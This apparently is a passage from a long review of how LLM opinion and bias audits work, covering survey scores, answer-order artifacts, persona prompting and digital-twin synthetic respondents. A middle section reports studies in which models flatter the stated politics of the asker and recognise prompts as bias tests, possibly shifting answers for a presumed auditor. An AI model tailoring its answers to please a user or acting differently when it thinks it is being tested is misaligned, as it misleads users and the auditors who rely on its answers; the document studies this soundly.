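Santurkar and colleagues reject matching human opinion as a general goal. They call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" and warn that a model that perfectly represented people's opinions might also reproduce their prejudices. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) offers some evidence for this. The study gave the World Values Survey to five models and had three of them, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, judge whether the answers violated human rights charters, including regional ones from Asia, Africa and the Arab world. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were least similar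 to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated the charters. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

That evidence is weak, because the five models differ in much more than whose values they match, and all are now old. A better test would change how well one model matches non-Western opinion and count the violations before and after. But the conflict is real. Wightman and colleagues think that religious people may score lower partly because some of the study's questions concern gay rights, on which most models either support equality or refuse to answer. A developer could close part of that gap by making the model less supportive of equal rights, but few people who complain of underrepresentation are asking for that.

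Factual questions raise a similar problem. The European set includes one on whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. Scientists have established that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, so a model that answers correctly will be farther from groups in which many people doubt this, and that distance is a sign of accuracy. An auditor can classify the questions in advance and report the scores with and without the factual ones. The auditor can do the same for questions about equal rights, although people will disagree more about which questions belong on that list.

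Santurkar and colleagues note that some companies encourage models to refuse to take a stance on contentious issues, but argue that a refusal also expresses an opinion. They are right that refusing to say whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt treats the question as open, which many people on both sides would dispute. Still, refusing both sides equally does not favor one of them the way an answer would. Surveys also handle refusals badly. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21 percent of the European prompts, and a score computed from the remaining answers does not show how the refusals affected any group.

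Matching also makes little sense in a single conversation. If 60 percent of a population supports a policy, a model that mirrors the population perfectly will support the policy in six conversations out of ten and oppose it in the rest. Each user sees only one answer and learns nothing about the split. A user would learn more from an accurate statement that 60 percent support the policy. Such a statement can include an unpopular or prejudiced view without endorsing it, and anyone can check it against a poll. Models are fairly good at estimating these percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6's stated percentages would score 0.911 on OpinionQA's scale, higher than any other result in the study.

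However, reporting percentages does not help someone who wants advice, because the model has to recommend something. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes an audit of 840 answers that three leading models gave to personal dilemmas, in seven languages and for ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the values people in those countries reported in the World Values Survey, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes of the country. A Nigerian who asks whether to put a career before family may therefore get advice that most people nearby would not give. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user wanted a local opinion or a different one, which an auditor cannot determine from a survey score.

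## Whether survey scores measure the model or the questionnaire

A representativeness score is informative only if a model's answers depend on what the questions ask. But the answers also depend on how the questions are worded, the order and labels of the answer options, the answer format, and who appears to be asking. Any of these can change which groups a model seems to underrepresent.

### Answers that follow the letter

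In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey on topics such as jobs, income and health insurance. The models ranged from small early ones to GPT-4 and Llama 3. As in OpinionQA, they recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. They then compared these with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans.

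The base models in the study each spread their answers about equally widely, whatever the question. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each model's answers were similarly spread on both questions.

The researchers then changed which answer stood beside which letter. On a question with *k* options, a model that responds only to content should pick the letter "A" in 1/*k* of cases, averaged over all the orderings. They defined A-bias as the departure from that rate:

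A-bias = *P*("A") − 1/*k*

Every model was substantially biased toward the answer labeled "A", and tuned models were about as biased as base models. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suspected that small models favor "A" because it often begins an English sentence. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and the small models then favored "I". When they used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions in the list grew, so better labels alone don't solve the problem.

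Survey researchers deal with order effects by randomizing the order of the answer options and averaging the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models chose every option about equally often. Two different behaviors can produce this result, and neither reveals a view on the question. A model that always picks "A" on a yes-or-no question averages 50 percent "Yes" across the two orders, and so does a model that gives each answer half the probability every time. Small models were closer to the first case, while many of the largest base models gave nearly even answers before any averaging.

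Tuned models' averaged answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### How even answers make a group look underrepresented

Suppose a model gives 25 percent to each of four ordered options. One group is divided on the question and another largely agrees. OpinionQA's score, which falls as the distance between two answer distributions grows, comes out as follows:

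| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| Divided group | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.967 |
| Agreed group | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.617 |

The second group looks badly underrepresented, even though the model expressed no view that its members could disagree with. The group would get the same score if 80 percent of its members had chosen option 1 instead.

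Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. For nearly every model, the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the model appeared to represent it. They found the same relationship in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In the OpinionQA polls, people with low incomes have the most evenly spread answers of the income groups, moderates of the political groups, and Protestants and Catholics of the religious groups. People over 65 have the least even answers of the age groups, and widowed people of the marital groups. Santurkar and colleagues named largely the same groups as best and worst represented.

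This could explain why people over 65 scored lower than young people in davinci, a base model trained without human ratings. But it doesn't prove that the model represents older people's views well. They may agree with one another more than young people do and also have written less of the training data. To separate these explanations, an auditor could take the questions on which older people largely agree and check whether the model's answers lean toward their consensus or away from it.

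A simpler check is to calculate the score that uniform answers would get for each group. Suppose a model scores 0.85 for the divided group above and 0.70 for the agreed one. It appears to represent the divided group better, but its score is 0.117 below that of uniform answers for the divided group and 0.083 above it for the agreed group. The auditor should report both the model's score and the uniform score for each group, not only the difference between them, because the largest possible gain over uniform answers is 0.033 for the divided group and 0.383 for the agreed one.

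The choice of distance measure also affects the result. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human security experts. The match looked close under Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used in GlobalOpinionQA, but poor for most models under a chi-square measure, which heavily penalizes giving too much probability to options that few people choose. For the uniform model and the agreed group above, the similarity calculated from their shares is 0.76 by the first measure (1 minus the divergence) and 0.31 by the second (1/(1 + *χ*²)).

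A related artifact affects comparisons between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries similarly, placing them near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose real values are near the middle will seem well represented even if the model has captured nothing specific to it. The study therefore adjusted its scores for the models' tendency to converge on a global average.

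### How much of this applies to current models

The uniform-answer artifact probably explains less about today's chatbots than about the base models of 2023. Three of the largest tuned models in the census study, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, were already exceptions on the OpinionQA polls, since the evenness of a group's answers did not predict their scores before the researchers randomized the order. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that more recent tuned models tend to give answers that are too similar, and one-sided answers affect the score differently. A model that always picks option 4 scores 0.883 for the agreed group above and 0.500 for the divided one. If the agreed group favored option 1 in the same proportions, the model would score 0.117 for it. Such scores depend on whether the model shares the group's opinion, as they should, but they also penalize groups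 whose members disagree.

Order and label effects have persisted. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) asked models to answer as members of demographic groups and reversed the response scale for half the answers. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the averages under the two orders differed by about 0.20, which is most of the distance between neighboring options on a five-option question. These models favored options later in the list, the opposite of what a preference for "A" would produce. An auditor therefore cannot apply one standard correction to every model.

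*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current tuned and reasoning models can still strongly favor "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question, and that the favored answer differs from model to model. The study also cites a 2024 experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues, which tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that wording changes known to sway human respondents generally did not affect the models in the same way. A questionnaire that works well for people may therefore distort a model's answers.

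Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how question format affects comparisons between cultures. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for an option's number instead of its text. The resulting shifts in the models' answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of prompts in each format, their formula gives half the difference between the two averages, so the actual shifts were about twice as large as reported.

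An auditor who uses only one format could therefore mistake a formatting effect for a cultural difference. Averaging over formats would remove much of this error, so the experiment is stronger evidence against single-format audits than against surveys in general.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether results on a few topics carry over to others. They had the models answer for 65 countries and grouped the countries by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions resembled the full grouping little more than random groupings would. The same was true of real people's answers, so the problem affects any short survey, not just surveys of models. So a model that matches Nigerians on religion may not match them on work or family.

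### Forced choices and free text

Chatbot users rarely ask a model to choose from four lettered options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test to examine whether this format affects models' answers. The test is an online quiz of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. The researchers found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers.

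The researchers first gave the quiz to ten models without forcing them to choose an answer. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. Two researchers then examined 100 of the invalid responses. In 95 of them, the model wrote that it could not hold or express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. When the researchers added demands such as "or I will lose my job", GPT-3.5 complied in most cases, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models gave fewer valid answers than they had under milder instructions. Forcing a choice therefore changes both the answers an auditor gets and which models the auditor can score.

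The next test used ten nearly identical wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B to 14. Both models' scores always fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the quiz's chart, but each model's scores shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on that chart.

Finally, the researchers asked the two models to write short pieces, such as a blog post, giving an opinion on each proposition. On about a third of the propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), a model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and never the reverse. This suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with a statement, whatever its politics. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes moved the answer from left to right, so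 an auditor could easily mistake a change in agreement for a change in ideology.

Free-text answers were only slightly more stable. When the wording changed, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. The free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so they were still a kind of forced choice.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different tests. This defense is fair for comparisons under one set of conditions, but less persuasive for ordinary conversations, because tests with the same format can produce the same errors.

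The gap between formats remains in newer models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten political topics in both formats, limiting free-text answers to 50 words. For the seven models with public weights, answers in the two formats fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6 percent of cases, and the scores correlated at 0.58. Some of the disagreement is probably scoring error. Three of the ten models also judged the free-text answers, and their combined verdict fell on the same side as human raters' in 80.5 percent of a sample.

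In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten models simulate respondents to four surveys of political attitudes and compared eight ways of obtaining multiple-choice answers from them. The method significantly changed how well the models' answers matched those of both individuals and groups.

Whether a question has a neutral option can determine the result. Mazeika and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to choose between two outcomes and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint and again found unequal preferences. When they added a fifth option for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

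The forced answers may still matter if someone builds a system that requires such choices, but they don't show that the model would favor one nationality when it can treat them equally. An opinion audit has the same problem when it removes "no opinion" from the answer options and then reports that a group's views are far from the model's.

### A conservative asker

A questionnaire may also suggest to the model what kind of person is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested whether this affects the usual finding that models lean left. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views.

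In April 2026, researchers gave three sets of questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The sets were the 62 Political Compass propositions, 25 items from a Pew political typology quiz, and 1,556 items from the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. For 1,540 of the poll items, they could compare each model's answer with those of Democrats and Republicans, using OpinionQA's distance measure.

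When the prompt did not say who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the 1,540 items, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 most partisan ones.

The researchers then asked the 500 items that most divided the parties, along with both quizzes, under six conditions. In one, a sentence before the question read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Four others instead named a progressive Democrat, a university researcher auditing AI, a left-leaning think tank, or a right-leaning one, and the last named nobody. Including the first round, the researchers collected 30,990 responses.

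| Who asks | Share of the 500 items on which the model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the share with nobody named |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, while the progressive asker raised it by only 10 to 17. With the conservative asker, all six models became closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved to the right of center, while GPT-4o stayed left of center, moving only from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2.

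Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one. They divided the average movement toward Republicans' answers (0.081) by the average movement toward Democrats' (0.010). This ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small. When they used distance from Democrats for both shifts, the ratio was about 13, and when they collected four answers per question instead of one, the average leftward shift disappeared. The difference between the two shifts is much more reliable. It hardly changed with the extra answers and had the same sign in all six models.

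### What the asymmetry can and cannot reveal

The asymmetry may be a ceiling effect. The models were already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the items, so that share could rise by at most 30 points but fall by as many as 77. The leftward shift covered between about a third and three-quarters of the available room, and the rightward shift between about a third and nine-tenths, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

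The distance measure is similarly limited because most comparisons used one answer per question, and a single answer cannot match the range of answers in a divided group. A model that already gives the Democratic majority's answer cannot get any closer to Democrats' views, whoever is asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel weigh the ceiling explanation against the possibility that training has made models resist conservative cues. They report that, across the six models, the farther left a model leaned by default, the more it moved toward the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and the less it moved toward the progressive one (−0.79). They argue that if models had firm ideologies, those farther left would resist a conservative cue more, so they interpret the pattern as a sign that models accommodate the person asking.

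The correlations are evidence against resistance, but so is the large rightward shift. The correlations don't distinguish the ceiling explanation from the more interesting claim in the paper's title, that the default lean is partly an accommodation to a presumed left-leaning auditor.

Suppose, for example, that two models have default positions of −0.6 and −0.8 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and that neither position depends on a guess about who is asking. If an asker states a political identity, each model moves halfway to that end of the scale. A conservative identity then moves the models right by 0.8 and 0.9, and a progressive identity moves them left by 0.2 and 0.1. The model farther to the left moves more to the right and less to the left, which reproduces both correlations. The average rightward shift is also almost six times the leftward one, even though neither model adjusts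 its answers to an auditor who states no identity.

Six models are also very few for a correlation. The 95 percent interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

The researchers' other experiments tested the claim more directly. They asked each model which answer the person asking wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan items, and then asked for its own answer. When the prompt named nobody, the models picked the answer that Democrats favor 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one. When the researchers asked the models to describe the asker, 94 percent of the responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Models in the hiring tests likewise identified transparent prompts as bias tests.

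This supports the view that the default prompt suggests an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the auditor's presumed politics cause the lean. A model might attribute its own default answer to the asker. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the unnamed asker at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint.

A further test counts against the claim that the left lean is mainly an accommodation to a liberal academic. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student, with no politics stated. If the claim were right, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of the lean. On average, the retiree and ordinary American descriptions moved answers away from Democrats' by only 0.032 and 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative on the same items, and the student description made almost no difference. GPT-5's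 answers moved more than average, by 0.143 for the ordinary American. All three descriptions still mentioned a survey or homework, so they may not have fully removed the impression of a test.

The default lean therefore seems fairly stable across users who don't state their politics, and an audit that reports this lean is measuring a real property of the model. But the audit doesn't describe the answers the model gives to users who say they are conservative.

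The size of the shift is in doubt because a model might interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used a clearer form, a short biography in which the user mentions being liberal or conservative along with their age, race, gender and education. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68. Among the models with public weights, the gap ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. The user's other traits had little effect.

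In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that free-text responses shifted both left and right. They asked 13 models to comment on invented news articles that contained evidence for both sides, and had other models score the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Descriptions of right-leaning users moved the two most responsive models by up to 9 points, and descriptions of left-leaning users moved them by up to 7. These shifts are much closer to symmetric than the eight-to-one ratio in the survey items, as one would expect if a ceiling caused most of that imbalance. But the prompt told the models that they were writing for the user described, which comes close to asking them to tailor the answer.

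Fu and colleagues also tested the effects of the user's identity and stated opinions separately. The models whose answers shifted most when they were told only the user's political type tended to shift least when the user stated an opinion without an identity (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.76). An auditor who varies only one of these signals could therefore mistake an unstable model for a stable one.

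The words in a question can have a similar effect without any mention of the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" and changed nothing else in the question. In the models with public weights, this reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9 percent of pairs. The rate for three commercial models was 4.2 percent, averaged over both formats. However, GPT-6 Luna reached 20.9 percent in multiple choice, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1 percent.

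Across changes in terms and premises, wording from the side liberals tend to favor moved answers 0.74 points from a survey baseline, while wording from the other side moved them 0.23 points. If a ceiling on the left had limited the answers, the liberal-favored wording would have moved them less than the other wording. However, the baseline used different questions, so the gap between the two wordings is more reliable than the share of it attributed to each side.

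### Checks for a survey audit

These experiments suggest six checks, which an auditor can run on the same questions:

| Check | What the auditor does | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Order and labels | Reverses ordered scales, shuffles unordered options and changes the labels | Scores under each version, and how often the answer follows the position instead of the content |
| Paraphrases | Writes several neutral wordings, and tests politically loaded terms separately | The range of scores, and how often the answer changes sides |
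| Several askers | Names nobody, then people with no stated politics, then people from each side | A score for each asker, not only the average |
| Uniform-answer baseline | Scores equal shares for every option against each group | Both scores for each group, and whether the groups' ranking follows the baseline |
| Free text | Asks for a short written answer and has people check a sample of the scoring | Agreement with multiple choice, and the error rate of the scoring |
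| Neutral answers | Runs the questions with and without a neutral option | The shares of neutral answers and refusals, and how the scores change |

An auditor needs the results for each version as well as their average. The census study showed that a model that always picks the first option can look evenly divided after averaging.

The multiple-choice checks are practical to run. For example, testing 100 questions in two orders, five wordings and four asker conditions takes 4,000 prompts per model. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can automatically reverse or randomize the options, change their labels and remove the middle or "don't know" category.

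Running many versions also gives an auditor more chances to pick out a striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned tests before collecting data. An auditor could preregister a main version and commit to reporting all the others. Röttger and colleagues add that auditors should limit their claims to the setting they tested. An auditor has good evidence that the model's default answers underrepresent people over 65 if that group scores lowest in every version and the uniform-answer baseline does not explain it. If the group scores lowest only when the options run in one order, the result is an effect of the questionnaire.

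## Asking models to answer as members of a group

A model's default answers can be far from the views of people over 65 even if the model can describe those views accurately on request. To find out whether it can, an auditor uses persona prompting, which means describing a person or a group in the prompt and asking the model to answer as that person would. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor takes a respondent from a real survey and turns the record into a description, such as a 70-year-old widow in Ohio who attends church every week.
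2. The auditor gives the model the description and a survey question, and tells it to answer as this person.
3. The auditor repeats this for every respondent, which produces a sample of synthetic respondents with the same mix of traits as the real sample.
4. The auditor compares the real and synthetic answers, either person by person or as answer distributions for each group.

The comparison also measures the model's steerability, which is how much closer its answers come to a group's real answers when it is told to answer as a member. If a model's default answers score 0.70 for similarity to the group's and its answers as a member score 0.78, its steerability is 0.08. A high score alone doesn't show that the instruction helped, because the default answers may already have been close to the group's.

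Companies sell synthetic respondents as a cheaper substitute for polling, so they can pass a model's errors about a group on to clients who have never surveyed its members.

### The case for synthetic respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for the method in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that a language model has no single set of opinions because it has learned from texts by many kinds of people. It should therefore contain the patterns that connect people's backgrounds with their views, and describing a person's background in the prompt should bring out the matching pattern. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. On this view, a model whose default answers lean toward one group may still answer accurately as members of other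 groups.

They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should be able to infer the described person's traits from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the description. And the relationships between answers, such as how strongly party affiliation correlates with opinions on taxes, should match those in human data.

To test this, the researchers wrote first-person descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, complete a sentence about how each person voted. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes on the field, reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between real and simulated votes for the elections from 2012 to 2020, but also reports that the method failed for independents.

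That failure limits what the high correlation shows. The descriptions included party, and a rule that Republicans and Democrats vote for their own party's candidate would also do very well. For independents, the model had to rely on the rest of the description, and that was not enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 had learned how party relates to voting, but much weaker evidence that a model has learned how, say, widowhood relates to opinions on privacy.

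### Matching averages, wrong relationships

In the main reply, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas defined by demographic and political traits, then asked how warmly each persona felt toward various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the personas' ratings varied less than those of the human respondents.

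The relationships between traits and ratings were also unreliable. When Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how ratings changed with each trait, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. In about a third of those cases the sign was wrong, so a trait that predicted warmer ratings of a group among real people might predict cooler ones among the personas. These errors can be missed if only averages are compared. For example, if half of the people are graduates who rate a group at 60 and the other half rate it at 40, a model that swaps the two ratings still gets the correct average of 50. The results also varied with small changes in wording, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

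A much newer model than ChatGPT 3.5 has similar problems. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 American adults. When the prompt contained only demographic traits, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times that of the real ones. The average correlation between pairs of attitude questions, ignoring its sign, was 0.36 in the simulation and 0.12 among the participants. Attitudes also correlated too strongly with ideology, at 0.57 instead of 0.26. Simulated conservatives held far fewer opinions that are atypical of conservatives than real ones did. A leading model in 2026 therefore still falls well short of the fourth of Argyle and colleagues' criteria.

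Newer models do not always have less of this weakness. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost little variation in the same demographic condition.

### Errors that cancel in the total

A synthetic poll can be much less accurate about each group in a population than about the population as a whole. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS against real polls. Its overall results were off by 6.6 points, but it was off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. According to Verasight, the system pulled every group toward an even split.

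Suppose 88 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans disapprove of a president, and the parties are the same size. If a model estimates 76 and 24 percent, it is off by 12 points for each party, but its overall estimate of 50 percent is correct. A client who checks a synthetic poll only against a published national figure would not notice the errors.

When Verasight raised the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The same increase in a poll of randomly chosen real people would have cut the margin of error from 4.4 points to 1.4. Nearly all of the synthetic poll's error must therefore come from how the model represents the public, which affects every synthetic respondent.

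THESEUS did best on questions that pollsters ask often. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The model's training data probably includes many published polls on presidential approval, so its accuracy there may come only from memorization. An auditor should use questions whose results were published after the model's training data ends.

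The Pew Research Center, whose surveys supplied the questions for OpinionQA, is the largest polling organization to test the method. In September 2026 it published a comparison of its own polls with synthetic ones answered by digital twins, each modeled on a real person's record. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the synthetic polls estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

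Flattening within groups could produce both of those patterns. Suppose 65 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy. If every twin gives the more common answer in its party, support becomes 100 percent among Democrats and 0 among Republicans, and the gap grows from 25 points to 100. When majorities of both parties agree, the same behavior produces unanimity. Verasight found that THESEUS instead pulled groups toward an even split, so models don't all distort the gaps between groups in the same direction.

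*Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes Verasight's first test, in which overall results for common political questions came within four points of the real ones, despite many errors in subgroups. Futurism reported that in a Verasight test, GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points.

Pew and Verasight both conduct surveys of real people, so they have an interest in finding that synthetic surveys fail. Other researchers have the opposite interest, since a startup based on Park and colleagues' work has raised $100 million. These conflicting interests are a reason to give extra weight to tests whose data anyone can download.

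### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest such test. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their traits, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. To create each person's digital twin, they put all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt and had GPT-4.1 answer new questions as that person. In 19 preregistered studies, 1,784 of the original respondents and their twins answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news.

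The researchers measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. The table gives the averages for twins and three simpler methods. The third column converts accuracy into average error on a seven-point scale.

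| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Average error on a 7-point scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with no model | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.00 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers (the twin) | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.20 |

An accuracy of about 75 percent is compatible with a correlation of 0.20 because the two numbers measure different things. The accuracy figure means that twins missed by about a quarter of the scale on average, not that they gave the right answer three times out of four. Random answers miss by only a little more than a third of the scale.

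As with Wightman and colleagues' European scores, a model can raise its accuracy by choosing the middle of the scale, but if it does so for everyone, its answers don't distinguish between people. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers do this. If the people's and the twins' answers both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that when two people differ, their twins differ in the same direction about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

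Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographic traits who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model using demographics alone might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

The twins were also a poor substitute for surveying people to estimate averages. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The researchers' rough calculation is that this is about as accurate as asking 10 people.

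GPT-4.1 was no longer a leading model by late 2026, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek did no better than the correlation of 0.23 it reached at temperature zero.

### Which people the twins fit, and how they err

Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The differences by education and income resemble the pattern that OpinionQA found in tuned models' default answers, so describing a person in great detail did not remove it. The greater accuracy for moderates may be partly an artifact, because twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Answers bunched near the middle of the scale are automatically closer to those of people who avoid its ends.

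Some errors had a consistent direction. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, twins' answers showed a stronger belief that others are fair and can be trusted, more acceptance of algorithms in hiring, and less concern about targeted advertising. A group that distrusts institutions or technology would therefore seem more trusting in a study that used twins. On questions with correct answers, twins also tended to respond as if they had perfect knowledge.

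The twins also reproduced famous results better than new ones. People tend to keep whatever option is preselected, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the classic result from published research, so tests based on well-known experiments will overstate how well twins predict behavior.

Peng and colleagues conclude that twins stereotype, because the twins' answers were closer to those of personas with only demographic traits (an average distance of 0.13 of the scale) than to the real people's (0.25). But this pattern could arise without stereotyping. If the 500 answers contain little that bears on a new question, even the best forecast based on them would be close to the demographic forecast, and both would be much further from the real answers, which vary within each group. Better evidence of stereotyping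 would be twins' answers that consistently err toward a false generalization about the person's group.

### What richer information adds

Park and colleagues' results are more favorable to simulation. Their participants spoke with an AI interviewer for two hours about their lives and opinions, then answered the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. Park and colleagues counted how often the model picked exactly the answer the participant had given, so their percentages can't be compared with Peng and colleagues' accuracy.

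| How the answer was chosen | Exact matches on 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model only demographic traits, as an ordinary persona prompt does, was barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Researchers sometimes obscure this by dividing the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported 85 percent on that scale. With the revised figures, the best simulation scores 92 percent, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 percent.

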